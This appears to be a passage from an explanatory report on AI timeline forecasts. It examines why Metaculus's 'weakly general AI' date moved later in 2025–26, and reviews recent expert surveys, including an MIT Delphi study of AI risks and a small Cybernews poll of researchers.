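Not every forecast has moved earlier since 2024. Metaculus is a website where anyone can predict future events, and one of its longest-running questions is when the first "weakly general" AI will exist. To count, a single system has to pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test and an old Atari game. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date moved later, to August 2028. Over the same period, AI did better than expected at mathematics, programming and METR's tasks.

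Part of the explanation may be that time passed. Suppose a forecaster always thinks the event is equally likely to happen in any month, with a 50% chance in the next two years. In August 2025, her 50% date is August 2027. If the event hasn't happened by July 2026, her 50% date is July 2028, which is 11 months later, although she hasn't changed her mind. The 50% year in AI Impacts' series would also drift later if researchers' expectations didn't change, which makes its move 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024 more impressive.

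The wording of the Metaculus question probably matters too. A company selling a coding agent has little reason to arrange a formal Turing test or to practise Atari games, so the question can stay open while AI gets much better at everything else. The forecasters are also a self-selected crowd, not a sample of AI researchers, so the later date is weak evidence of whether researchers in general have become more cautious. But it shows that people who follow AI closely can watch it beat their expectations on test after test and still not expect general AI any sooner.

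### Newer surveys of researchers

Portfolio notes that the answers behind AI Impacts' forecast of 2042 were more than 18 months old when it was published in September 2026. Respondents gave them before GPT-5, before agents that could work for hours and before the mathematical results of 2026. Any effect of these developments on the HLMI date will show up only in the next round.

Newer surveys don't fill the gap, and the largest covered AI risks instead. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes this study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM reports no date for AGI and no opinion on scaling from the experts, who included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

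The MIT study's method would suit the AGI question, though. The study used three rounds of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read their colleagues' reasons, and answer again. If AI researchers did the same to estimate a date for AGI and the probability that current methods are enough, an observer could see which arguments changed their minds, and whether a change in one answer led to a change in the other.

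The Forecasting Research Institute put its 2026 question about AGI to a panel that isn't limited to AI researchers. The Cybernews poll is the most recent poll of AI researchers on both the date and the method. It took place after almost all the developments described here, and a small majority of respondents still thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. But the poll is too small and its sample too uncertain to show how far opinion across the field has moved since the AAAI and AI Impacts surveys.
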